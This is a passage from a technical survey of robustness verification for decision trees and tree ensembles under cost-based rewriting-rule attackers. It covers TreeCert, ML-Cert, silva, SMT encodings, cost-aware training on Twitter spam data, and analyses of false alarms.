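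3. Cut this interval at the model's thresholds for that feature. Keep one value from each piece, along with the ends of the interval and any ends of rule conditions inside it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from each new input with the remaining budget.
5. Run the model on every input in the list.

Step 3 covers the attacker who starts at 9.5 because 10, the end of the rule's condition, goes on the list. In the worked example, the end points alone give six representatives when starting from (6,8). The tree labels (6,8), (6,9) and (6,10) as −1, and (5,8), (4,8) and (5,9) as +1.

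The method gives exact answers, and it also works for ensembles because it only has to run the model. But the list of sequences can get too long to be practical. If r rules apply each time and step 3 keeps s values for each rule, applying m rules in a row produces up to (rs)^m sequences.

In the TreeCert paper, Calzavara and colleagues measured how long the listing takes for single trees. On census data, with four rules that cost 5, 5, 10 and 10, the time roughly tripled each time the budget rose by 20, and it exceeded 12 hours at a budget of 100. On house sales, the listing was slow even with a small budget because the tree had many different thresholds.

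The paper describes the growth on the census data as exponential in the budget, but it tests too few budgets to establish this. The four rules change four different features, so the order of use doesn't matter, and many sequences end at the same input. If we count only how often the attacker uses each rule, there are 30 combinations at a budget of 20, then 175, 588 and 1,485 at budgets of 40, 60 and 80. These counts grow by factors of 5.8, 3.4 and 2.5, which average out near the observed tripling. In the long run, they grow only as the fourth power of the budget.

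It is harder to keep the list from growing exponentially with the number of features. If the attacker's budget allows flipping n yes-or-no features and the model tests all of them, the list may need to include all 2^n versions of the input.

### One fixed price per feature

In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara and colleagues use a simpler attacker to study resilience, which requires stability in a whole neighbourhood of x. Each feature has an integer cost and one interval of permitted changes. The attacker chooses a set of features whose total cost is within the budget and changes each of them once. A feature that the attacker can't change has the interval [0, 0]. Changes have no preconditions on the features' current values.

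This can describe the attacker at (4,11) who can either raise x1 by 2 or lower x2 by 2. The intervals are [2, 2] and [−2, −2], both costs are 1, and the budget is 1. It can't describe the two-rule attacker at (6,8), who can lower x1 by 1 at a cost of 5 or by 2 at a cost of 10, because a fixed cost would be the same for both changes.

Two of the norms are special cases:

- For an L0 attacker who can change k features, every interval is unlimited, every price is 1, and the budget is k.
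- For an L∞ attacker with limit k, every interval is [−k, k], every price is 1, and the budget is the number of features.

The L∞ case works only because the attacker can't change a feature twice. Suppose repeated changes were allowed, and each of two features had one rewriting rule with the range [−k, k]. A budget large enough to use both rules once would also cover using the lower-cost rule twice, which can move that feature by 2k. This agrees with the claim in *Treant* that rules cover *or approximate* distance-based attackers.

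*Beyond Robustness* also uses an L1 attacker in an illustration, but fixed costs can't describe one. With two features, an L1 ball of radius k contains the changes (k, 0) and (0, k), so both features' intervals must include k. It also contains (k/2, k/2), so the budget must allow changing both features together. The attacker can then make the change (k, k), which has an L1 size of 2k and lies outside the ball. The same argument rules out L2. In general, fixed costs produce one box for each set of features that the attacker can change within the budget, and a finite number of boxes can't form a shape with sloping or curved sides.

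Rewriting rules can approximate an L1 attacker. If each use of a rule changes a feature by up to a small step s at cost s, and the budget is k, the attack set is a staircase-shaped region inside the L1 ball of radius k. A proof of stability would therefore not cover the whole ball. Increasing the budget by s for each feature makes the region contain the ball. Verification is then sound for the L1 attacker but may raise false alarms. Smaller steps reduce this risk but make the list of representatives longer.

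The experiments in *Beyond Robustness* gave every feature change the same cost, so the budget limited only how many features the attacker could change. Each change could be at most 0.03, 0.07 or 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the dataset. The attacker therefore had both an L0 limit and an L∞ limit.

### Prices and the knapsack problem

Verifying an ensemble of one-test trees is easy under L0, where every feature counts the same, but not once features have different prices.

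In the earlier example of three stumps, we can treat the distances to the thresholds as prices and the L1 limit of 10 as the budget. The attacker then faces the same knapsack problem as before. Any other knapsack problem can be written this way by giving each item its own feature, with the item's weight as the price and its value as the drop. This construction doesn't need the p-th roots that Wang and colleagues use in their proof.

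Attackers defined by rewriting rules lead to the same problem. One use of a rule is enough to cross the only threshold in a stump (a tree with a single test), so the attacker gains nothing by repeating it. Exact verification is therefore NP-hard for either kind of attacker, even if every tree is a stump.

However, knapsack is hard only when the numbers are large or very precise, and prices usually aren't. With whole-number prices and a budget of 120, a budget table like the one for large-spread boosted ensembles has only about 120 columns and takes almost no time to fill in. Deeper trees are still hard to verify whatever the prices, by the 3-SAT argument.

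### Costs in the solver's objective

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, use attack costs both to train a model and to measure how hard it is to evade. (The first author is not the Chen of the clique method.) An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating sets a maximum change, and these limits form a box around every training example. For each threshold it considers, the training algorithm finds the examples that the attacker could push across the threshold and places each one on whichever side makes the split worse.

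To evaluate the model, they change the objective of the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues. The solver minimises the weighted sum of all feature changes, with separate weights for increasing and decreasing each feature. An infinite weight forbids a change. The rest of the encoding can stay the same, because the cost of moving a feature into a given interval is still a constant. The result is the minimum cost of a successful attack, so the model is stable against any attacker with a smaller budget.

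Under this objective, the cost depends on the size of the change, while a rewriting rule has a fixed cost per use, and this difference can decide whether an attack exists. For the example tree with input (9,8) and a budget of 10, if raising x2 costs 4 per unit, the attacker can raise it to just above 10 at a cost of slightly more than 8, which changes the label. With rule r2, two uses raise x2 to exactly 10, which is not enough to change the label, and a third would bring the total cost to 12, which exceeds the budget. Rule r1 can lower x1 only to 7, which is also not enough, so the tree is stable on this input under the rewriting rules.

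Chen and colleagues state that their threat model has "the same expressiveness" as the rule-based one, but this is true only at a single split, where one feature matters and the attacker can spend the whole budget on it. Their training constraint gives each feature its own interval, so the attack set is always a box. The attacker at (6,8) can reach (4,8) and (6,10) but not (4,10), and no box matches this attack set because any box that contains the first two points also contains the third. They also say that the constraint captures L1 attackers, which is wrong for the same reason. They leave a total budget for each category of cost to future work.

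The main experiment concerns spam links on Twitter. The data contain about 187,000 malicious and 236,000 harmless tweets, with 25 features scaled from 0 to 1. Three changes have a high cost. Two would require the spammer to rent more servers that tolerate illegal content, and the third would require control over where the machines are. Posting many more tweets has a medium cost because it draws attention to the account. Removing hashtags has almost no cost.

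They trained 19 boosted models with different cost limits and compared them with an ordinary model and three models trained against L∞ attackers. The table's last column gives the average minimum attack cost, with weights of 1, 2, 4 and infinity for negligible, low, medium and high costs.

| Trained against | Accuracy | False positives | Cost to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
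| Cost limits, model M6 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |
| Cost limits, model M2 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Cost limits, model M13 | 94.5% | 5.9% | 0.109 |
| L∞, 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| L∞, 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| L∞, 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |

The attacker's cost of evading M2 is 10.6 times that of evading the ordinary model. Part of this difference may come from model size, since the ordinary model had 30 trees of depth up to 8, while the others, including M2, had 150 trees of depth up to 24.

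The comparison with L∞ training is less clear than the paper suggests. M6 is better than the L∞ model with a limit of 0.03 in every column. But the L∞ models with limits of 0.05 and 0.1 have higher evasion costs than any of the 19 cost-trained models under all four sets of weights tested, though they also have lower accuracy and more false positives. M13 has the same accuracy as the L∞ model with a limit of 0.05 and fewer false positives, but its evasion cost is lower. The L∞ models were also trained with an older algorithm, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cost limits.

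Training against a stronger attacker did not always help either. In the group of models that includes M2, the limit on how much the training attacker could change the lowest-cost features ranged from 0.08 to 0.32. The cost of evading the model peaked at 0.106 with a limit of 0.12 and fell to 0.034 with a limit of 0.32.

### Who sets the prices

In all of these studies, the researchers set the attack costs themselves. Chen and colleagues at least base theirs on the spammer's business, considering how much money a change costs, whether it breaks the attack, and whether it makes the attacker conspicuous. For *Treant*, Calzavara and colleagues chose the features to attack after examining their importance and the distribution of their values, which gives little indication of what changing them would cost a real attacker.

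Costs chosen in this way can vary widely. *Treant* and the TreeCert paper both use a dataset of wines and let the attacker raise the alcohol content of weaker ones. In *Treant*, a rise of 0.5 percentage points costs 20, and the largest budget is 120. In the TreeCert paper, a rise of 0.01 costs 5, and the largest budget is 60. The attacker can therefore add up to 3 percentage points in *Treant* but only 0.12 in the TreeCert paper. The TreeCert paper's rules were meant mainly for testing the tool, but a proof of stability under one set of rules would mean little to someone who thought the other set more realistic.

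If the user overestimates the cost of a rule, the verifier can make no mistake and still produce a proof that doesn't hold for the real attacker. For the input (6.5, 8) in the worked example, the attacker needs two uses of r1 to bring x1 down to 5. At the true cost of 5 per use, the budget of 10 is just enough, and the attack succeeds. A user who estimates the cost at 6 would get a total of 12, which exceeds the budget, and a proof that the tree is stable.

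Overestimating the attacker is safer than underestimating it. Lower rule costs, wider preconditions, larger ranges and a larger budget can only add inputs to the attack set, so a proof for the stronger attacker also covers the real one, though it leads to more false alarms. Omitting a rule is the most dangerous error because it is equivalent to giving that rule an infinite cost.

Doubling the budget is the same as halving every cost, so a wrong budget has the same effect as getting every cost wrong by the same factor. Calzavara and colleagues tested how such errors affect training. Forests that Treant trained for a much smaller budget performed almost as well against the strongest attacker as forests trained for the correct one. This is encouraging for training, but it concerns measured performance rather than proofs. The experiment also changed only the budget, so it didn't test what happens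 if the user greatly overestimates the cost of changing one feature.

Users who are unsure of the budget can instead compute the minimum cost of an attack, as the modified MILP does, and then judge whether any attacker would spend that much. The costs they assign must still be correct relative to one another.

How much an attacker will pay also depends on the reward. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) points out that the defender has to estimate how much the attacker values each success, as well as the costs and the budget. Someone applying for a loan of 500,000 has more reason to pay for forged documents than someone applying for 5,000. A verifier that checks one input at a time can use a different budget for each applicant, but someone has to set those budgets.

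## Attackers written as programs

Listing every representative attack gives exact answers, but the list can grow too long when the attacker's budget is large. Calzavara and colleagues designed TreeCert to avoid making this list. They write the attacker and the tree as a single program and use static analysis, which establishes facts about all runs of a program without running it. TreeCert is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms.

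### The tree and the attacker as one program

A decision tree can be written as nested if-else statements. For the example tree, the program tests whether x2 ≤ 10 and, if so, whether x1 ≤ 5. Each leaf becomes a return statement with the value +1 or −1.

The attacker's part runs first and changes the input. For the attacker with rules r1 and r2 and a budget of 10, it works as follows:

1. Choose r1, r2 or "stop" at random.
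2. After choosing a rule, check that the feature's current value meets the rule's condition and that the remaining budget covers the cost.
3. If both checks succeed, add a random amount from the rule's range to the feature and subtract the cost from the budget.
4. Go back to step 1, unless the choice was "stop".

The random choices have no probabilities. They stand for decisions the attacker is free to make, and the analysis has to cover all of them. The "stop" option lets the attacker leave part of the budget unspent. Without it, the program would run forever once the budget was too small for either rule.

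The inputs that this program can produce from x are exactly the attack set A(x), so the tree is robust on x if no run returns the wrong label. If the analysis shows that only the correct label can be returned, TreeCert reports the input as safe. Otherwise it counts the input as an error, which gives an upper bound on the loss under attack.

A program can also describe attackers that rewriting rules can't. It could switch an applicant from married to single by changing the "married" and "single" columns in one step, for a single cost. It could let her hide a second job only if she has one, or discard any altered application in which loan payments exceed income. Each takes only a line or two of code.

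### Sets described by linear inequalities

Like silva, TreeCert uses abstract interpretation, but it encloses the possible values in polyhedra instead of boxes. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, such as x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 7. A box is a polyhedron in which each inequality contains only one variable, so it can't represent that a large change to one feature leaves less of the budget for another.

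The attacker who starts from (4,11) and can either raise x1 by 2 or lower x2 by 2 shows the difference. The smallest box around the attack set caused a false alarm at (6,9). The smallest polyhedron around its three points, (4,11), (6,11) and (4,9), is a triangle with three inequalities:

x1 ≥ 4, x2 ≤ 11 and x2 ≥ x1 + 5.

The tree outputs −1 only if x1 > 5 and x2 ≤ 10. In the triangle, x1 > 5 implies x2 > 10, so the tree labels the whole triangle +1 and the false alarm disappears.

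Polyhedra can still contain inputs the attacker can't produce. Every polyhedron is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The triangle therefore contains (5,11), although this attacker can only raise x1 by exactly 2. Urban and Miné also point out that polyhedra take much more computation than intervals.

### From the attacker's loop to four inequalities

TreeCert analyses the attacker before processing any test input. It uses x1 and x2 for the original values of the first and second features, and x1′ and x2′ for the altered values. It also adds a counter for each rule, here c1 and c2, which goes up by 1 whenever the attacker uses the rule.

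The analysis starts with an unaltered input and both counters at 0. It works out what one round of the loop can do to this set, merges the result with the starting set, and repeats the process until another round adds nothing new. The final inequalities hold however often the loop runs:

- x1 − c1 ≤ x1′ ≤ x1
- x2 ≤ x2′ ≤ x2 + c2
- c1 ≥ 0 and c2 ≥ 0
- 5c1 + 4c2 ≤ 10

The first two lines hold because each use of r1 lowers x1 by at most 1 and each use of r2 raises x2 by at most 1. The last line is the budget. The inequalities don't depend on the input, so TreeCert computes them once for the whole test set.

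For the input (6,8), TreeCert sets x1 = 6 and x2 = 8, which gives 6 − c1 ≤ x1′ ≤ 6 and 8 ≤ x2′ ≤ 8 + c2. It then follows the tree:

1. The first test is x2′ ≤ 10. According to the paper, the input always passes, because x2′ could exceed 10 only if c2 were above 2, which would break the budget.
2. The second test is x1′ ≤ 5. The input can pass if c1 is at least 1, which costs 5 and is within the budget.

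The leaf for B1 is therefore reachable, and its label is +1. TreeCert reports a possible attack, which is correct because the attacker can produce (5,8).

### Fractional rule uses

The inequalities alone don't support the paper's argument about the first test. If c1 = 0 and c2 = 2.5, then 5c1 + 4c2 is exactly 10, and x2′ can be as high as 10.5. The attacker can't use a rule two and a half times, but a polyhedron includes fractional points unless the analysis excludes them, which here would mean rounding the limit on c2 down from 2.5 to 2. Calzavara and colleagues don't mention this rounding, so it is unclear whether the program does it.

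The omission doesn't affect the answer for (6,8), where a real attack exists. It would change the answer for (9,8), where the tree is stable against this attacker, as the previous section explained. If the counters can be fractions, the analysis finds that x2′ might reach 10.5 and raises a false alarm.

Rounding once at the start isn't always enough. The earlier tree that outputs +1 only if x1 ≤ 5 and x2 > 9 is stable at (6,8), because an attack would cost 13. With fractional counters, c1 = 1 and c2 = 1.2 cost only 9.8 and appear to reach (5, 9.2). Limiting c2 to 2 in advance doesn't exclude this point. The analysis has to round again after the test on x1, when at most 5 of the budget remains for r2, so c2 can be at most 1.

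TreeCert is still sound, because fractional counters only add inputs to the set. They can cause false alarms, but they can't cause TreeCert to miss an attack.

### What widening loses

The tree's part of the combined program has no loop but the attacker's part does, although Urban and Miné describe the whole program as loop-free. The loop is a problem for the analysis because the merging may take a long time or never finish.

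Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with a variable i that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 in each round. The analysis finds the range [0,0], then [0,1], then [0,2], and so on. If the range is still growing after a set number of rounds, the analysis applies widening, which replaces the growing bound with infinity. The range becomes [0, ∞) and the next round adds nothing, so the analysis finishes. It stays sound but loses the upper limit on i.

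The budget in the example allows the attacker at most two rule uses, so the merging should finish quickly. Larger budgets or lower costs allow more uses, which require more rounds of merging. If the analysis has to apply widening, it loses the inequality 5c1 + 4c2 ≤ 10. The other inequalities still show which way each feature can move, but not how far.

For the example tree, TreeCert would then raise an alarm for every input with the label −1, because x1 could apparently fall to 5 or below from any starting value. It could still prove stability for every input with the label +1, because the two rules only lower x1 and raise x2, which can never move an input from B1 or B3 into B2. TreeCert would raise many more false alarms for a tree and an attacker where the directions of the rules did not prevent such moves.

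### TreeCert's results on three datasets

Calzavara and colleagues tested TreeCert on single trees with up to 1,024 leaves and wrote four rules for each dataset. The numbers in brackets are the costs.

| Dataset | Prediction | Permitted changes | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | income above $50,000 | capital gain up by 200 (5), capital loss down by 200 (5), working hours up by 1 (10), age up by 1 (10) | 20 to 80 |
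| House | price at or above the median | living space up by 50 (5), land up by 50 (5), average living space of the 15 nearest houses up by 50 (5), year of construction up by 10 (5) | 10 to 40 |
| Wine | quality score of at least 6 | residual sugar down by 0.01 (2), alcohol up by 0.01 (5), volatile acidity down by 0.01 (5), free sulphur dioxide down by 0.1 (5) | 20 to 60 |

Each rule also has a condition. For example, only houses with at most 3,000 square feet of living space can have that value raised.

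TreeCert's false alarms were measured by comparing its results with the exact list of representative attacks. The table shows the lowest and highest budget for each dataset. The false positive rate is the share of safe inputs for which TreeCert raised an alarm, and the next column gives the share of alarms that were false.

| Dataset, budget | False positive rate | False share of alarms | Error rate without attack | True loss under attack | TreeCert's bound |
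|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Census, 80 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| House, 10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| House, 40 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Wine, 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Wine, 60 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

TreeCert overstated the loss by at most 0.02, which is accurate enough for comparing two models or estimating the overall risk. When it is used to check individual houses, about one alarm in twelve is false at a budget of 40.

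On Wine, a budget of 60 allows up to 30 uses of the sugar rule. The low false positive rate suggests that the analysis still kept the budget inequality at that point, since losing it would probably have caused far more false alarms.

TreeCert always finished within an hour, and its running time changed little with the budget, whereas the exact list quickly became impractical as the budget grew. But the comparison can measure TreeCert's accuracy only where the exact list is feasible. Calzavara and colleagues expect similar accuracy at larger budgets because the budget had little effect on accuracy in their tests. The evidence for this is weak, since the false positive rate rose with the budget on House and Wine, and a large enough budget could trigger widening.

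### Trace partitioning in ML-Cert

The later tool, ML-Cert, adds trace partitioning, which keeps some of a program's cases separate instead of merging them. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of a program that sets i to 1 if j is positive and to −1 otherwise. An interval analysis that merges the two cases shows only that i is between −1 and 1. With trace partitioning, the analysis keeps the cases separate and gives the exact value of i in each.

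For each feature, ML-Cert separates the case in which the attacker has changed it from the case in which the attacker hasn't, so two features give four cases. When it analyses a test input, it discards the cases that the input's original values rule out.

This matters when an input fails a rule's condition. A house with 3,200 square feet of living space is above the limit of 3,000, so the attacker can't change that value. The merged inequalities no longer contain this condition, so with a budget of 40 and a cost of 5 per use, they would allow eight uses of the rule and a living space of up to 3,600. If the tree has a threshold at 3,400, this could cause a false alarm. ML-Cert avoids it by discarding the case in which the attacker has raised the living space.

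The paper's own illustration, the input (5,11) in the example tree, is less convincing. Here r2 doesn't apply because x2 is above 10, and the paper claims that only trace partitioning can prove the input safe. But r2 can only raise x2, so the inequality x2 ≤ x2′ already keeps x2′ at 11 or more, and the label stays +1.

In the experiments, trace partitioning reduced the number of alarms. The table shows results for trees with 256 leaves at the highest budget. Since both versions are sound, the additional alarms raised without partitioning are all false.

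| Dataset, budget | Alarms with partitioning | Alarms without | Time per input with partitioning | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 60 | 636 | 636 | 0.73 s | 0.29 s |
| House, 40 | 364 | 419 | 0.26 s | 0.39 s |
| Wine, 60 | 500 | 523 | 0.26 s | 0.20 s |

Keeping more cases can also save time, as it did on House. Calzavara and colleagues cite earlier work in which an analysis without trace partitioning needed many more rounds to finish its loops.

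Across the 16 combinations of dataset and budget in the main experiments, ML-Cert raised only nine false alarms on trees. Its bound matched the true loss under attack to two decimal places every time. It was also faster than the exact list, taking 46 minutes instead of 2.4 hours on Census with a budget of 60, and about 6 minutes instead of almost 4 hours on House with a budget of 40. At these budgets, a user who can wait a few hours could still get an exact answer from the list.

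Larger trees did not slow the analysis down much. On Census, increasing the number of leaves from 256 to 1,024 raised the average time per input from 0.64 to 1.01 seconds at the highest budget. Neural networks took longer, and one trained on Census needed about 7 hours for the test set at a budget of 60.

### Distance-based attackers as programs

The 2020 experiments tested only rule-based attackers, but the 2022 experiments also included an L∞ attacker, whose program adds a random amount between −k and k to each feature under attack. Calzavara and colleagues used a separate limit for each feature, equal to the largest change from a single use of the corresponding rule.

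This attack set is a box, so the analysis doesn't need polyhedra. On the trees, intervals took 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per input and polyhedra took 0.13 to 0.27. Both raised the same number of alarms on Census and Wine, but intervals raised one more on House (267 compared with 266). The extra alarm may come from an input whose range ends exactly at a threshold, because a closed interval can't express that a value must be strictly above the threshold.

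Calzavara and colleagues suggest using intervals first and polyhedra only for the inputs that raise an alarm. For a neural network trained on House, they estimate this would cut the total time from about an hour to 12 minutes. The same approach could work for attackers with budgets, although intervals would probably leave more inputs to check with polyhedra.

### Ensembles and unrestricted programs

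Neither tool verifies ensembles or models that predict a number. For a single tree that predicts a number, the analysis would return a set containing the values of all reachable leaves. For an ensemble, the program would contain the code for every tree and then add up the outputs or count the votes. Calzavara and colleagues had not yet studied how accurate or fast this would be. Urban and Miné agree that the method extends to ensembles and note that it is not complete.

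Accuracy could suffer because the analysis normally merges the cases after each tree. In the earlier example of three voting trees, the first is wrong if feature 1 is at most 10, the second is wrong if feature 1 is above 12, and the third is never wrong. If a wrong vote counts as +1 and a correct one as −1, the sum is at most −1.

After the first tree, the analysis would describe the feature and the first vote with one polyhedron. If the feature can range from 9 to 13, this polyhedron keeps the first vote below −1/3 whenever the feature is above 12, which is enough to prove that the sum stays negative. If the feature can range from 9 to 20, the polyhedron allows a first vote of almost 0.6 just above 12, so the analysis could not rule out a positive sum and would raise a false alarm. Trace partitioning could prevent this by keeping the leaves of each tree separate, but the number of cases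 could grow exponentially with the number of trees.

The claim that the attacker can be any imperative program also goes further than the experiments. Both tools read the attacker from a file of rewriting rules and generate the program themselves. A user with a different kind of attacker would have to write the program, and might also need to add variables that help the analysis. For example, Calzavara and colleagues added the counters c1 and c2, which are not part of the attack, so that the analysis could find useful inequalities such as the one for the budget.

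Some attackers are easy to write as programs but hard to analyse accurately, because polyhedra can only describe linear relations. According to the 2022 paper, existing methods may be imprecise for models with nonlinear arithmetic, and the same should apply to attackers. If a loan model uses the ratio of debt to income and the applicant can misstate both, the program needs only one division to compute the new ratio. But the analysis would have to enclose the possible results in a polyhedron, which could include ratios that the applicant could not produce within the budget.

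## Whether the other methods can express rule-based attackers

Calzavara and colleagues describe TreeCert as the first sound verifier for decision trees that can handle attackers written as programs. They argue that earlier verifiers could not handle an attacker defined by rewriting rules and a budget. If they are wrong, existing ensemble verifiers may be able to verify tree ensembles against such an attacker, which TreeCert cannot do because it analyses only single trees.

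### The argument against silva and SMT solvers

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Silva is sound only if the set it starts from contains every input in A(x).
- An SMT solver needs a formula that describes A(x) directly, in what the paper calls closed form.
- With rewriting rules, A(x) is unknown in advance, because it results from applying the rules.
- Silva and SMT solvers therefore suit only attackers whose attack sets have a short mathematical description, such as norm balls.

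Calzavara and colleagues write of silva that checking whether a set covers A(x) is computationally infeasible in general, and they note that the silva program supports only L∞ attackers. They are less certain about VeriGB, which uses SMT, and say only that it is unclear whether the approach could be adapted to more expressive attackers and still be fast enough.

They object that VoTE "is not proved sound", but this doesn't affect which attackers it can express. Ranzato and Zanella also note that VoTE has no formal proof of soundness or completeness. In their 2021 review, Urban and Miné describe VoTE and silva as complete and TreeCert as incomplete. These assessments of VoTE are compatible, since a method can be sound and complete without a published proof.

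However, the review compares the tools on different attackers. VoTE and silva are complete for boxes, while TreeCert is meant for arbitrary programs. As Urban and Miné explain, Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. Incompleteness is therefore unavoidable for arbitrary programs, but it may be avoidable for rewriting rules.

### A box that covers the attack set

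Silva needs a set that covers A(x), but the user can provide one without knowing A(x). Ranzato and Zanella's soundness theorem holds for any such set, so the user can construct one that is guaranteed to cover A(x) instead of checking whether a given set does.

For rewriting rules, the user can work out how far each feature could move if the attacker used the whole budget on it. In the example with rules r1 and r2, a budget of 10 and the input (6,8) give the box [4,6] × [8,10]. With the census rules and a budget of 80, capital gain can rise by up to 3,200, capital loss can fall by up to 3,200, and working hours and age can each rise by up to 8.

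Silva would be sound on these boxes, but it could raise many false alarms. Making all four census changes in full would require a budget of 320, four times the attacker's.

TreeCert also relies on a covering set. Its first stage computes inequalities that describe a polyhedron containing A(x). If the silva program supported polyhedra, it could start from the same inequalities and apply them to a whole ensemble.

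### Attack sets made of boxes

A set that covers A(x) is enough for soundness, but an exact answer requires A(x) itself. Calzavara and colleagues treat A(x) as unknown until the attacker has applied the rules. However, their definition of a rule implies that A(x) is always a finite union of boxes. They don't draw this conclusion, but the proof is short.

The instances an attacker can reach with a given sequence of rules form a box. Each feature starts with a single value. A rule's condition keeps only the values between a and b, and the rule then adds an amount between δₗ and δᵤ. Both steps turn an interval into another interval. Since each rule tests and changes only one feature, the attacker can combine any values from the resulting intervals. Every rule has a positive cost, so the budget allows only finitely many sequences.

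The order of rules for different features doesn't matter. If each feature has one rule, the number of times the attacker uses each rule determines the box. The verifier can ignore the many boxes that lie inside larger ones. For the attacker at (6,8), this leaves the three boxes described earlier.

For the census rules, which cost 5, 5, 10 and 10, only combinations that use the whole budget of 80 matter. Dividing by 5 gives the equation

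n₁ + n₂ + 2n₃ + 2n₄ = 16,

where nᵢ is the number of times the attacker uses rule i. If n₃ + n₄ = m, there are m + 1 ways to choose n₃ and n₄, and 17 − 2m ways to choose n₁ and n₂. Adding up (m + 1)(17 − 2m) for m from 0 to 8 gives 285 boxes. The same kind of count works for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Highest budget | Rule costs | Boxes needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 40 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 165 |
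| Census | 80 | 5, 5, 10, 10 | 285 |
| Wine | 60 | 2, 5, 5, 5 | 455 |

These numbers apply if a rule permits any change up to its maximum. The paper says, for example, that a citizen can raise capital gain "by 200", which could also mean exactly 200. In that case, each of the 1,485 combinations counted earlier produces at most one input, so a user could simply run the model on each input.

A verifier that accepts any box can check the boxes one at a time. The model is stable on x exactly when it is stable on every box, so a complete box verifier gives an exact answer for this attacker, including for ensembles. TreeCert doesn't guarantee one even for a single tree.

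The running time depends on the model. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* reports that silva took an average of 0.03 milliseconds per person on a random forest with 1,427 leaves, trained on the same census data. At that speed, 285 boxes would take about 9 milliseconds. On a forest with 14,148 leaves for crime data, silva averaged about 2 seconds for small numerical changes, so 285 boxes would take almost 10 minutes. These estimates are rough because the boxes in those tests had different shapes.

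The number of boxes can also grow quickly with the number of rules. If 20 features have one rule each, all rules cost the same, and the budget allows ten rule uses in total, the attack set can require about 20 million boxes.

### The cheapest way into each leaf

For a single tree, a verifier does not need to list the boxes. Each rule concerns only one feature, so the lowest cost of reaching a leaf box is the sum of the lowest costs of moving each feature into its interval. The attacker can reach the leaf if this sum is within the budget.

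From (6,8), reaching B1 costs 5 and reaching B3 costs 12, so the minimum cost of a successful attack is 5. The calculation resembles the single-tree method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, with costs in place of distances. If several rules change the same feature, the verifier must find the lowest-cost sequence of those rules, but it can still treat each feature separately.

For single trees, this also solves a problem that Calzavara and colleagues leave to future work: finding the smallest budget that lets an attacker cause a given error rate. The user can compute the minimum cost of a successful attack on each test input, counting inputs that the tree already misclassifies as 0, and sort these costs. For an error rate of 20%, the answer is the lowest cost at which the attacker can get 20% of the inputs misclassified.

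For ensembles, a search like Veritas's could use the same sum to reject any combination of leaves that costs more than the budget. Adding another leaf can only shrink the combination's box, so the cost cannot fall and the rejection stays valid. The search would not have to list 20 million boxes, although it might still have to examine very many leaf combinations.

### A formula for the solver

An SMT formula can represent the attacker's steps directly, with a new copy of the feature values for each step and a variable for the remaining budget. At each step, the attacker either does nothing or applies one rule whose condition holds and whose cost is within the remaining budget. With a budget of 80 and a lowest rule cost of 5, the census attacker can apply at most 16 rules, so 16 steps are enough.

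Cutting off a program after a fixed number of steps usually makes verification unsound. Urban and Miné explain that this technique, called bounded model checking, can find errors near the start of a run but can't prove that none occur later. TreeCert avoids this problem because the budget limits the number of steps. The loop in its program can run for more than 16 rounds, but the extra rounds change nothing because the chosen rule doesn't apply or would exceed the budget.

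A shorter formula is sometimes available. If the solver requires TreeCert's counters c1 and c2 to be whole numbers, the inequalities for the attacker at (6,8) describe the three boxes exactly. These inequalities are a closed form of A(x), which a user could combine with VeriGB's formulas for the trees. For an input near the end of a rule's permitted range, the user would need further constraints to enforce the rule's condition.

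An SMT solver can therefore express rule-based attackers, but how fast it would be is unknown. VeriGB often timed out on large ensembles even with L∞ attackers. The extra steps or counters would probably make the problem harder, although a small budget might rule out many leaves.

### False alarms on the three-box example

Checking the boxes separately can also be more accurate than using a polyhedron. For example, suppose a tree outputs +1 if x1 ≤ 4.5 and x2 > t, where t ≥ 8, and −1 otherwise. The attacker starts from (6,8) with rules r1 and r2 and a budget of 10. Lowering x1 to 4.5 takes two uses of r1, which use up the budget, so the attacker cannot also raise x2. The tree is therefore stable for every such t.

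The table shows which sets would cause a false alarm at three different thresholds.

| Threshold t | One covering box | TreeCert's inequalities, fractional counters | Smallest polyhedron | Three separate boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | false alarm | safe | safe | safe |
| 8.5 | false alarm | false alarm | safe | safe |
| 8.25 | false alarm | false alarm | false alarm | safe |

The covering box contains (4,10), which the attacker can't reach within its budget. TreeCert's inequalities include the budget, but their fractional counters allow 1.5 uses of r1, which take 7.5 of the budget, and 0.625 uses of r2, which take the remaining 2.5. The attacker then appears to reach (4.5, 8.625). This point is below the threshold of 9 but above the other two thresholds.

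The smallest polyhedron around the three boxes is a triangle with corners at (4,8), (6,8) and (6,10). It contains (4.5, 8.5), which causes the false alarm at 8.25. Every convex set that covers the three boxes also contains this triangle, so no single polyhedron can avoid that alarm.

Trace partitioning, which ML-Cert uses, could avoid it by splitting the attack set. If both features have changed, the attacker must have used r2 at least once. An analysis that records this would compute a cost of 11.5 for 1.5 uses of r1 and one of r2, which exceeds the budget.

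Such cases may be uncommon in practice, because TreeCert raised few false alarms in its tests. A user could first check a single covering box or a polyhedron, then check the separate boxes only if that check raises an alarm.

### Silva with other kinds of sets

A year after the TreeCert paper, *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* used silva with attack sets that are not norm balls. Its fairness checks replace A(x) with the set of people similar to a person x.

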